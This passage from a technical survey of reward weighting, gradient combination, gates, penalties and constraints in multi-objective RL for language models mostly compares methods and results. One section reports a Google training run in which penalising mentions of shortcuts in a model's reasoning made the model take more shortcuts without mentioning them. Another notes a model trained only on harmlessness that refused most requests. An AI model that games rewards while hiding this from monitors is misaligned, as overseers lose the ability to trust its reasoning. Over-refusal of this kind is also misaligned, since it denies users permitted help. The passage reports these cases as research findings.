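Suppose length has a saturation of 0.95 and correctness 0.5, and both start with a weight of 1. With γ at 0.75, the weights become 0.11 and 0.59. A short wrong answer might have a normalised advantage of +1 for length and −0.5 for correctness. GDPO adds these to get +0.5 and reinforces the answer. With the new weights, the sum is −0.19, so training discourages the answer. Wang and colleagues derive the value of γ at which the sign changes, which is about 0.30 in this example.

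The table compares several methods for training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on maths problems with rewards for correctness and brevity. It gives average accuracy on four benchmarks over two or three training runs per method. DVAO adjusts the weights by reward variance, GD²PO reduces conflicts between the advantages for different rewards, and Focal adapts a method that tracks the saturation of rubric criteria.

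| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8 | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6 | 487 |
| GD²PO | 39.5 | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0 | 508 |
| Focal | 45.3 | 574 |
| SAW | 47.4 | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9 | 856 |

Two of the adaptive methods did worse than GDPO with fixed weights, so adapting the weights does not always help. The two best methods wrote answers about 75% longer than GDPO's, so they gave up some brevity for accuracy. Length alone can't explain their scores, since GRPO's answers were almost as long and far less accurate. But a lower fixed weight on length might also have made GDPO's answers longer and more accurate.

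In separate runs on maths with two or three rewards, models trained with saturation-aware weighting were more accurate than those trained with GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, but more of their answers exceeded the length limit in 10 of the 15. On coding, saturation-aware weighting led to more passed tests on three of four benchmarks, but also to more bugs on two of those three.

Wang and colleagues point out that a reward can be far from its maximum and still be hard to improve. If a judge never gives more than 0.7 for style, the saturation of style never exceeds 0.7, and the method will keep reserving weight for an impossible improvement.

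### Adaptive weights in e-commerce dialogue

*One Model, Multiple Goals* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes MORE, a dialogue system at ByteDance. MORE makes sales calls and answers customers' questions, so its replies need to sound natural and get details such as credit limits and interest charges right. When the team simply added rewards for reasoning and conversation, both got worse, and the standard deviation of the reasoning score during training rose from 0.030 to 0.073.

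MORE therefore uses the two kinds of reward in separate stages instead of adding them together. It first trains the model on questions with checkable answers, such as the interest on a 30-day loan. It then trains the model on conversational rewards, including naturalness, faithfulness to the dialogue and coverage of what the user needs. During this second stage, a KL penalty helps limit forgetting by penalising divergence from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from the end of the first stage.

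The weights for these conversational rewards depend on the size of their gradients. MORE ranks the gradients from largest to smallest and sets

weight = 1 − (rank − 1) / n,

where n is the number of rewards. With five rewards, the weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Using ranks prevents one enormous gradient from taking nearly all the weight.

Without adaptive weights, the naturalness score on the sales data fell from 1.65 to 0.97, the reasoning score from 1.55 to 1.44 and the faithfulness score from 1.28 to 1.18. This is the largest benefit of adaptive weighting in any of these studies, and it comes from real dialogue. However, the training rewards and the test scores came from the same prompts. Human reviewers preferred MORE to three other systems, but the version without adaptive weights was not among them.

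In a 14-day trial, MORE raised sales conversions by 16.5% in relative terms, and by 30.1% among users who answered the call. In customer service, user satisfaction rose by 1.1%. The systems it replaced used fixed scripts or retrieved stored answers, so these gains reflect the entire switch to a trained language model and provide little evidence about the weights.

### Lagging rewards or improving ones

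SAW and saturation-aware weighting favour rewards that lag behind. MORE and Lu and colleagues' gradient-based method favour rewards with large gradients, on which the model can currently make fast progress. Liao and colleagues' role-playing method also favours dimensions that are improving.

Both approaches give less weight to a mastered reward, but they can give completely different weights to a reward that the model almost never earns. Suppose three pass-or-fail rewards have pass rates of 95%, 50% and 2%, and each depends on its own parameter, the log-odds of passing, so that a reward with pass rate p has a gradient of p(1 − p). The rules then divide the weight as follows.

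| Reward | Pass rate | SAW | Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 95% | 3% | 6% | 33% |
| Knowledge | 50% | 12% | 35% | 50% |
| Style | 2% | 85% | 58% | 17% |

SAW makes good use of the rare successes in style if they are genuine, but if the judge passed those replies by mistake, SAW uses most of the training signal to reinforce the mistake. MORE is safer in that case, though style could lag behind the other rewards for a long time. Rules that favour lagging rewards are therefore better suited to programs that check responses, which rarely pass one by mistake, than to judges of dialogue.

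### Adjusting the gradients directly

Another group of methods leaves the rewards unchanged but combines their gradients differently. These methods come from multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) describes several, including PCGrad and the Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA).

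Suppose the gradient for knowledge is still g_1 = (1, 0), but the gradient for style is now four times as long, g_2 = (−2, 4). Their sum is (−1, 4). A small step in that direction improves style but makes knowledge worse, because the −2 in the style gradient outweighs the 1 in the knowledge gradient.

PCGrad removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. If g_1 · g_2 is negative, it replaces g_1 with

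g_1 − (g_1 · g_2 / |g_2|²) · g_2.

Here g_1 · g_2 is −2 and |g_2|² is 20, so the new knowledge gradient is (1, 0) + 0.1 · (−2, 4) = (0.8, 0.4). Its dot product with g_2 is zero, so a small step along it leaves style unchanged. The same calculation turns the style gradient into (0, 4), which leaves knowledge unchanged. PCGrad adds the two results to get (0.8, 4.4), and a small step in that direction improves both.

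MGDA instead chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. If that sum is zero, no small step improves every objective to first order. Otherwise, a small step in its direction improves them all. In the example, the weights are 0.88 on knowledge and 0.12 on style, which gives the direction (0.64, 0.48) and improves both at the same rate.

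*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies a drawback of improving all objectives at equal rates. An objective that is almost fully optimised often has a small gradient, and MGDA gives small gradients the most weight, so it can slow progress on objectives that still need work. The paper's method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to the power p before running MGDA. With p = 1, all the rescaled gradients have the same length, and each objective improves in proportion to the length of its original gradient.

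| Method | Direction | Rate for knowledge | Rate for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−1, 4) | −1 | 18 |
| PCGrad | (0.8, 4.4) | 0.8 | 16 |
| MGDA | (0.64, 0.48) | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | (0.28, 0.45) | 0.28 | 1.24 |

The learning rate sets the size of the step separately, so only the ratio between the two rates in each row matters.

Li and colleagues used GAPO with PPO to make Mistral-7B more helpful and less harmful. To save memory, they calculated the gradients only for the model's last layer. The scores below are from a dataset with separate human ratings for the two qualities, and higher is better for both.

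| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.33 | 1.78 |
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 |

The model trained only for harmlessness refused most requests. GAPO beat MGDA on both qualities, so rescaling the gradients helped, but this comparison doesn't show that either method is better than a well-chosen weighted sum. GAPO also produces a single compromise, regardless of which quality matters more. A variant for users with a preference normalises the gradients and then adds them with fixed weights, so the developer still has to choose weights.

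PAMA, which He and Maghsudi published in 2025, also adapts MGDA to language models. According to Lu and colleagues, its original tests involved only two objectives, such as writing film reviews that were both positive and long. Lu and colleagues reimplemented it for their maths experiments because the code was not public. Accuracy with PAMA was between 34% and 38%, compared with at least 75% with fixed weights. Such a large gap could reflect a problem with the reimplementation as well as with the method.

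### Tuned fixed weights as a baseline

Research on multi-task learning suggests that these methods may not be worth the extra effort. Kurin and colleagues compared MGDA, PCGrad and similar methods with an equally weighted sum of the tasks' losses, the simplest alternative. They used the same code for every method, along with standard techniques against overfitting, such as early stopping. None of the specialised methods consistently beat the plain sum in supervised or reinforcement learning.

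Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods looked better because they work partly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less compute can also do. Several earlier papers reported results on the validation data they used to select their models, and did not show how much results varied between runs.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) also found, in large experiments on language and vision tasks, that the specialised methods did no better than ordinary training with tuned fixed weights.

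These results may not carry over fully to language models trained on several rewards. In multi-task learning, each task usually has its own correct outputs, whereas a dialogue model's rewards all apply to the same response. The responses also change as the policy learns, so the best weights early in training may be wrong later.

The closest tests on language models are two 2026 comparisons, one by He and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues, with mixed results. In He and colleagues' four tool-calling comparisons, gradient-based weighting beat equal weights three times and lost once. In Wang and colleagues' maths experiment, three adaptive methods beat GDPO with fixed weights, while DVAO and GD²PO did worse than it. Both teams were testing their own methods against competing ones.

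Neither comparison included the tuning of fixed weights that Xin and colleagues consider important. In He and colleagues' runs with two rewards, gradient-based weighting took 2.6 to 2.9 times as long per step as equal weights. A developer could use the same computing time for two or more complete runs with different fixed weights and keep the best. This objection is weaker for saturation-aware weighting and SAW, which need only statistics that training already produces, but γ also needs tuning. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, its best value was 0.5 for one model and around 0.75 for another.

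## Role-playing dialogue trained on three conflicting rubrics

Role-playing is a good test of training on several rewards because a detailed answer can easily stop sounding like the character. Liao and colleagues developed a role-playing method called MOA (Multi-Objective Alignment), which adapts the weights on three rewards during training and leaves some rollouts out of the update. They also trained on each reward separately, which gives direct evidence of how much the three conflict.

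### The task and the three rubrics

Each training example gives the policy a description of a character, the conversation so far and a question to answer in character. Liao and colleagues took the examples from two synthetic datasets, RoleMRC and OpenCharacter, and used about 310,000 for SFT and another 20,000 for reinforcement learning.

In *RoleMRC*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to expand one-sentence descriptions into 10,200 character profiles and to write dialogues for them. Some questions fall outside what the character would know, such as when a web developer is asked about foods that raise the platelet count. In other examples, a system instruction restricts the assistant to a topic such as the weather, and the assistant should refuse to answer questions about anything else.

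During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o compares every rollout with reference material and scores it for basic dialogue, persona knowledge and style compliance. The knowledge rubric also covers whether the reply answers or refuses as the character should, and a reply that is too wordy for a simple question scores zero on this rubric.

In the one group of 16 rollouts that the paper prints, every rollout has full marks for basic dialogue, so this rubric does not affect the ranking. Knowledge and style scores correlate at +0.22, so the more knowledgeable replies were, if anything, slightly better in style, although one group is weak evidence.

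Liao and colleagues found that, after SFT, their models gave very similar replies to the same prompt, and that sampling more randomly hardly helped. They therefore had the policy write out the character's feelings, knowledge and goals before each reply. They also replaced one of the 16 rollouts with a reply from GPT-4o.

If the policy's own 15 replies all have the same score, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from them. Adding one better reply from GPT-4o gives that reply an advantage of +3.87 and each of the others −0.26, so the policy learns to imitate GPT-4o.

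### How MOA weights the rewards and drops rollouts

MOA records the average of each reward over recent training steps and fits a straight line to it. Extending the line by one step gives a predicted average. The residual of reward k is

u_k = mean_k − predicted_k,

and its weight is

w_k = exp(β u_k) / (exp(β u_1) + … + exp(β u_m)).

This formula, a softmax, turns the residuals into positive weights that add up to 1. A larger β makes the weights more uneven. The reward furthest above its trend gets the largest weight and becomes the pivot for that step. Liao and colleagues reason that the policy should learn the easiest dimensions first, and they treat an unusually high average as a sign that a dimension is currently easy.

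MOA then keeps the largest set of rollouts in which a higher pivot score always goes with a higher weighted total. It gives all other rollouts an advantage of zero, so the policy doesn't learn from them.

For example, suppose four rollouts average 0.85 for basic dialogue, 0.40 for knowledge and 0.50 for style, while the trends predicted 0.85, 0.40 and 0.43. Style is the pivot, with a residual of 0.07. If β is 10, the weights are roughly 0.25 for basic dialogue, 0.25 for knowledge and 0.5 for style.

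| Rollout | Basic dialogue, knowledge, style | Weighted total | GRPO advantage, equal weights | Advantage with MOA's weights | Final MOA advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 1.0, 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.0, 0.4) | 0.35 | −1.31 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.0, 0.6) | 0.50 | −0.61 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 4 | (1.0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 1.14 | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Rollout 1 has the worst style but a higher total than rollouts 2 and 3. Keeping it would mean dropping both of them, so MOA drops rollout 1, which GRPO with equal weights would have reinforced quite strongly. As a result, the policy learns nothing from rollout 1, the most knowledgeable reply in the group.

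The paper's pseudocode does not always find the right set. If a fifth rollout scored (0, 0, 0.9) and the weights stayed the same, its total would be 0.45. The pseudocode would then drop rollout 3 and keep the fifth, even though the fifth scores higher than rollout 4 on style but has a lower total. The team's code may handle this correctly.

The residuals may also be a poor measure of progress. In the pseudocode, the current average covers only the rollouts for one prompt, so style could appear to be improving just because that prompt's character is easy to imitate.

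### Where the improvement came from

Liao and colleagues tested their models on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o as the evaluator. *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) has 10,000 questions for 200 characters, with replies rated from 1 to 5 on five tasks, such as speaking like the character and justifying the character's actions. RoleMRC's test set has five yes-or-no measures, scored here as the share of replies that pass. The table gives the average of the five scores for each benchmark. "Without multi-objective part" means training with the written-out thinking and the GPT-4o reply, but without MOA's weights or dropped rollouts.

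| Benchmark | Model | SFT | GRPO | Without multi-objective part | Full MOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaGym | Qwen3-1.7B | 4.25 | 4.41 | 4.50 | 4.53 |
| PersonaGym | Llama-3.1-8B | 4.43 | 4.24 | 4.80 | 4.86 |
| PersonaGym | Qwen3-8B | 4.58 | 4.34 | 4.70 | 4.75 |
| RoleMRC | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| RoleMRC | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| RoleMRC | Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

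With Qwen3-8B, full MOA beat GRPO by 0.41 points on PersonaGym, but 0.36 of that came from the thinking and the GPT-4o reply. On RoleMRC, those two additions accounted for 0.12 of the 0.16-point gain. The multi-objective part helped in all six comparisons, so it probably has some effect, but its gains were mostly small. The paper does not report how much results vary between training runs.

The thinking seems to matter most on RoleMRC. With Qwen3-8B, a version of MOA that kept the GPT-4o reply but left out the thinking scored 0.47, lower than SFT. It scored 0.83 on style compliance but followed the priority of system instructions only 37% of the time, compared with 93% for full MOA. If this version still used MOA's weights and still dropped rollouts, those steps did not prevent very uneven scores. Liao and colleagues did not ask the models to think during testing, so the benefit must come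 from what the policy learned in training.

Two smaller experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B tested the multi-objective part in more detail. Removing the rule for dropping rollouts lowered the RoleMRC average from 0.58 to 0.56. The rule raised instruction priority from 0.68 to 0.75 but lowered the knowledge score from 0.47 to 0.44, as one might expect, since it can discard knowledgeable replies. On PersonaGym, MOA scored 4.50, while training on the rewards in turn and training only on the reward with the largest spread both scored 4.35.

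The results for plain GRPO are mixed. *CRPO* (2026), which proposes a different role-playing method, reports that algorithms designed for problem solving often make characters less faithful and cause "style collapse". In Liao and colleagues' runs with Llama, GRPO scored lower than SFT on both benchmarks, but with Qwen3-1.7B it scored higher on both. With Qwen3-8B, it scored lower on PersonaGym and higher on RoleMRC. The largest PersonaGym losses with Qwen3-8B were in choosing and justifying actions, at about 0.5 points each, while the score for speaking like the character fell by only 0.23. A conflict between knowledge and style therefore can't be the whole explanation.

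MOA's Qwen3-8B model also beat GPT-4o on RoleMRC, by 0.75 to 0.62, but it was trained on data from the same source as the test, and GPT-4o presumably was not. SFT alone raised the instruction-priority score to 0.88, compared with GPT-4o's 0.66.

### Training on one rubric at a time

The clearest evidence about conflict between the rubrics comes from runs that trained on a single rubric but kept the thinking and the GPT-4o reply. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, and its first three columns of figures are RoleMRC measures.

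| Training | Knowledge range | Style compliance | Instruction priority | RoleMRC average | PersonaGym average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 4.58 |
| Basic dialogue only | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 4.68 |
| Knowledge only | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 4.67 |
| Style only | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 4.76 |
| All three, without multi-objective part | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 4.70 |
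| Full MOA | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 4.75 |

Training on knowledge did not improve style, but it hardly harmed it. Style compliance was 0.33 both after SFT and after training on knowledge, and the PersonaGym score for speech fell only from 4.18 to 4.16. These results don't support Liao and colleagues' claim that training on knowledge substantially degraded style.

Training on style did much more damage. Style compliance rose to 0.95, while instruction priority fell from 0.88 to 0.35 and the multi-turn instruction score fell from 0.66 to 0.39. RoleMRC's priority test counts a reply as correct only if it refuses, and the style rubric doesn't check for refusals. A policy trained on style alone may therefore have learned to give colourful answers to questions it should have declined.

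Even this conflict is milder than it looks. Training on all three rubrics, without any special method for combining the rewards, gave a style score of 0.64 and an instruction priority score of 0.90. On every RoleMRC measure, full MOA scored at least as high as the run trained on basic dialogue alone, so adding the other two rubrics did not lower those scores. With Llama, full MOA scored 0.99 for style and 0.81 for instruction priority.

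Lu, Li and colleagues also improved both qualities, using DPO. Their training pairs included replies in the character's voice alongside plain versions. After SFT on RoleMRC and other data, DPO raised a Llama model's style score from 67% to 97% and its priority score from 74% to 83%. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, DPO lowered Qwen3-8B's instruction priority from 0.88 to 0.58. They had used GPT-4o's replies as the preferred reply in each pair, and GPT-4o scored only 0.66 on this measure. The two studies used different evaluators, but their opposite results suggest that the choice of examples can matter as much as the method for balancing rewards.

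The conflict between the rubrics barely shows in PersonaGym scores. The run trained on style alone averaged 4.76 and full MOA averaged 4.75, so a team that evaluated only on PersonaGym would have had no reason to train on three rubrics.

### What the improvement theorem assumes

Liao and colleagues prove that, for a small enough β, MOA's weights produce a larger expected improvement per step than equal weights. However, the proof leaves out the case that MOA is meant for. Let g_k be the gradient for reward k, v_k its weight and η the step size. The policy moves by η(v_1 g_1 + … + v_m g_m), and the proof measures the improvement in the weighted total of the rewards. It assumes that the gradients are orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is zero. The improvement is then approximately

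η (v_1² |g_1|² + … + v_m² |g_m|²).

The proof also assumes that each residual equals a constant times the length of the gradient, plus random noise. When β is small, MOA's weights are close to 1/m + (β/m)(u_k − ū), where ū is the average residual. Substituting these weights into the formula shows that MOA improves the total by about

η · (2β/m) · Cov(u_k, |g_k|²)

more than equal weights do. This covariance is positive if the rewards that are furthest above their trends also have the largest gradients.

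This assumption rules out conflict, since opposing gradients have a negative dot product. When gradients oppose each other, giving more weight to the larger one can lower the other reward.

The proof's measure of improvement also favours uneven weights. Suppose two orthogonal gradients have lengths of 2 and 1. Leaving out η, equal weights give an improvement of 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 1.6, and weights of 1 and 0 give 4. By this measure, the best policy update ignores one reward completely, because the improvement from each set of weights is measured on a total that uses those same weights.

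A fairer comparison would judge both sets of weights by the same total. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 improve an equally weighted total by 1.4, compared with 1.25 for equal weights. The larger improvement comes only from taking a longer step. For steps of the same length, equal weights do slightly better.

### GPT-4o as teacher, judge and evaluator

GPT-4o wrote the RoleMRC dialogues, supplied a reply for every training group, scored the rollouts and evaluated the finished models. The knowledge and style rubrics also share much of their wording with the two benchmarks' evaluation prompts. High test scores may therefore partly reflect GPT-4o's preferences. Lu, Li and colleagues had chosen GPT-4 Turbo as RoleMRC's evaluator to reduce this bias.

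Language models often favour their own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that when a response failed an objective criterion, judges could be more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge also gives inflated scores to a model that learned from the output of the judge or a related model. MOA's policy learned from GPT-4o's replies, so its scores could be inflated in this way. The SFT model also learned from GPT-4o's dialogues, but plain GRPO did not have a GPT-4o reply in each group.

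Liao and colleagues checked their results by having Claude evaluate PersonaGym replies. GPT-4o's average fell from 4.85 to 4.66 and MOA's from 4.75 to 4.66, so the two tied. Liao and colleagues conclude that the choice of evaluator has little effect. But the two tied only because Claude rated MOA 0.48 points higher for speaking like the character. It rated GPT-4o higher on the other four tasks. Claude did not evaluate the SFT model, GRPO or the version of MOA without its multi-objective part, so the check provides no evidence about which part of MOA helped.

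In a second check, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max replaced GPT-4o as the training judge and as the source of the extra reply. The policy averaged 4.69 on PersonaGym, below the 4.75 with GPT-4o but still well above SFT and GRPO. Errors specific to GPT-4o as a training judge therefore can't explain most of the gain.

Other errors could be common to many judges. Samuel and colleagues found that PersonaGym's scores generally correlate well with people's, but they give an example of strong disagreement. One model, asked to describe a painting as a 22-year-old writer from London, replied in exaggerated slang ("like, literally speaking to my soul"). The two automatic evaluators gave its language an average of 4.5, while people gave it 2. MOA's replies also rely heavily on slang, such as the New Zealand student's "Whoa, guys" and a young New York farmer's "Dude". Some of MOA's improvement in style may come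 from language that judges reward but people find overdone.

### What a cleaner test would need

The comparison between GRPO and full MOA changes the thinking, the GPT-4o reply and the multi-objective part at once. Testing every combination of these three would take eight training runs per model, and the paper reports four at most. Repeating each run several times would show whether a difference of 0.05 on PersonaGym is more than chance.

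A test of the multi-objective part should compare MOA with versions that use the same thinking and the same GPT-4o replies. These should include tuned fixed weights and GDPO, which the study did not compare with MOA. Another version could choose the pivot at random. If it did as well as MOA, the trend lines would be unnecessary, and the benefit would come from concentrating on one reward at a time or from dropping rollouts.

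The final evaluation should use judge models that played no part in training, and rubrics worded differently from those used in training. *PersonaArena* (2026), another role-playing benchmark, uses three judges from different developers and a fourth model to settle large disagreements. Such a panel would reduce the effect of any one judge's bias, but Pombal and colleagues found that several judges together still show some self-preference. Hiding the models' names would not solve this either, since it had very little effect on self-preference in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers.

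People should therefore rate at least a sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that human assessment is essential, but they only compared a few examples themselves. A larger study seems feasible, since the five annotators who checked PersonaGym agreed well (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For role-play in murder mystery games, *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.47 between three language-model judges.

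## Gates, penalties and constraints in place of weights

In a weighted sum, a high score for style can make up for a low score for knowledge, even if the weights change during training. Developers often want one dimension to take priority instead. For example, a medical answer should be short, but being correct matters more.

A gate prioritizes the primary requirement by giving a secondary reward only to responses that meet it. A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each violation. A constraint sets an acceptable level of violation, and training adjusts the penalty for violations until the policy reaches that level.

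### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

In the GDPO paper, Liu and colleagues gate one reward on another with the rule

gated r_k = r_k if r_l ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where r_l is the primary reward, r_k the secondary one and t the pass mark. In their maths experiment, a response earned the reward for staying within 4,000 tokens only if its answer was correct.

| Answer | Total without gate | Total with gate |
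|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

The gate gives the length reward only to correct answers, which breaks the tie between a long correct answer and a short wrong one. Halving the weight on length would also break that tie, but a short wrong answer would still score higher than a long wrong one. When every rollout for a problem is wrong, GRPO's normalisation cancels the lower weight, so the policy learns to cut its answers short on the problems it fails most often. With the gate, all those rollouts score zero and produce no update.

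The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on two sets of competition problems.

| Training | AIME accuracy (%) | AIME too long (%) | AMC accuracy (%) | AMC too long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 85.6 | 82.9 | 57.2 |
| GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 | 83.8 | 0.6 |
| GRPO with gate | 53.3 | 29.2 | 82.9 | 8.6 |
| GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 | 84.0 | 0.3 |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7 | 12.3 | 85.9 | 3.8 |

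With GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's accuracy before training, but the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. That is a good trade-off for a developer who puts correctness first. The gate helped GRPO less. Accuracy rose on AIME but on none of the other four test sets, even though many more answers exceeded the limit.

Weights also became more useful once the gate was in place. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of over-long answers.

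With a gate, the policy gets no signal on the secondary reward until it meets the primary requirement. If a policy solves a problem 2% of the time, 72% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no correct answer, and the policy learns nothing about length from those groups. This matters little in maths, where developers can choose easier problems. In dialogue, a policy that rarely passes a gate on knowledge would hardly improve in style, so the developer might have to start with a low pass mark and raise it later.

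When a judge gives graded scores, a small error near the pass mark can also change the total reward a lot. Suppose the style score counts only if the knowledge score reaches a pass mark of 0.6, and two replies both score 0.9 for style. If the judge gives them 0.59 and 0.61 for knowledge, their totals are 0.59 and 1.51. The second reply gets an extra 0.9 because of a 0.02 difference that may be noise.

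### Rejecting whole groups of rollouts

A gate can also determine which rollouts the policy learns from. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu et al.) uses gates this way for tasks that have a reference answer but no exact check. Its main reward is based on how probable the model's reasoning makes the reference answer, and it gives the most weight to the tokens whose probability varies most between rollouts.

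To prevent the policy from learning from groups in which every rollout is bad, the model from before reinforcement learning writes a short list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, and the team checks that the reference answer satisfies them all. A group of rollouts then has to pass two tests:

- At least one rollout must satisfy each criterion.
- The quarter of rollouts with the highest rewards must each satisfy at least 60% of the criteria.

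Suppose a group has eight rollouts and the list has five criteria. The group is rejected if all eight rollouts miss the same criterion, or if either of the two highest-scoring rollouts satisfies only two criteria. The policy learns nothing from a rejected group, but the prompt comes up again later in training.

The gates raised the trained model's win rate against the untrained one from 57.8% to 61.6% for revising paragraphs of scientific papers, and from 54.2% to 56.1% for medical questions. The score barely changed for legal contracts, where answers follow a fixed format that is hard to cover with a rubric.

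Xu and colleagues also tried adding the rubric verdicts to the reward as a graded score. The models did worse on both paragraphs and medical questions, and the paragraph model stopped making revisions. When the scores are added, a reply that changes nothing can still earn a high total from the other reward, whereas a gate rejects the group. A different weight on the rubric might have prevented this, but the comparison supports using the rubric as a gate rather than as points.

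The policy was never rewarded for satisfying the criteria, yet it satisfied more of them as training went on, including on prompts it had not seen. The gates rejected 19.6% of groups for paragraph revision and 10.4% for medical questions. They would reject far more with a long rubric, because a group fails the first test if it has even one unexplored criterion, and Xia and colleagues found such criteria in most questions. These gates therefore need a short list of essential criteria.

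### Penalties and what they detect

With a penalty, the reward becomes

R = r − P · v,

where v is 1 if the response breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and P is the size of the penalty. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so taking P away from every violation has the same effect as adding P to every response that obeys the rule. A fixed penalty is therefore a weight on obeying the rule, and the developer has to make it large enough. If breaking the rule typically gains 0.3 in helpfulness, a penalty of 0.2 will not prevent it. If the judge notices only half of the violations, the penalty has to exceed 0.6.

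A larger penalty does not help if the policy can avoid detection, because hiding a violation avoids the penalty just as well as not committing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to earn reward without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

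Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a similar run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which suggests the penalty caused the decline.

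The model's reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so it was still of some use for monitoring. But anyone judging the penalty by the number of mentions would have thought it was working. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Penalties work better when a violation is hard to hide. Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiment penalised output in languages other than Chinese, so the policy could avoid the penalty only by writing in Chinese, as the team wanted.

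### How a constraint finds the price

Choosing the penalty P requires knowing how much the policy can gain from a violation. With a constraint, the designer instead sets the acceptable level of violation, and training adjusts the penalty to meet it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to helpfulness and harmlessness.

Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model C on the safety judgements. The cost is positive for responses that C classifies as harmful and negative for those it classifies as harmless.

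Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't guarantee that for every possible response, so Dai and colleagues constrain the average instead:

maximise J_R, subject to J_C ≤ 0,

where J_R is the average of R over the policy's responses, J_C is the average of C plus d, and d sets how strict the constraint is. If d is 3, the average cost must be −3 or lower.

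The Lagrangian combines the two quantities:

L = J_R − λ · J_C, with λ ≥ 0.

The Lagrange multiplier λ sets how much reward is needed to offset one unit of cost. Training changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it. While the policy violates the constraint, J_C is positive and a higher λ lowers L, so λ keeps rising. If the policy more than meets the constraint, J_C is negative and λ falls towards zero. When the policy exactly meets the constraint, J_C is zero and λ stops changing.

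The derivative of L with respect to λ is −J_C. Lowering L by gradient descent with step size α therefore gives

new λ = λ + α · J_C,

with λ set to zero if the result is negative. Dai and colleagues adjust the logarithm of λ instead, which keeps λ positive. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to ln λ is −λ · J_C, so their update is

new ln λ = ln λ + α · λ · J_C.

In the second round of training, d was 3, λ started at 0.5 and α was 0.04. Suppose the average cost is −1 at the first step. Then J_C is −1 + 3 = 2, so ln λ rises by 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.04, and λ rises to 0.520. If the average cost at the second step is −4, J_C is −4 + 3 = −1, so ln λ falls by 0.04 × 0.520 × 1 = 0.021, and λ falls to 0.510.

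The policy update divides L by 1 + λ to keep the size of the update stable. The reward then has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). In the example, the weight on the cost rises from 33.3% to 34.2% and then falls to 33.8%. Constrained training still uses a weighted sum at every step, but the measured violations determine the weights.

### Safe RLHF's results and its average constraint

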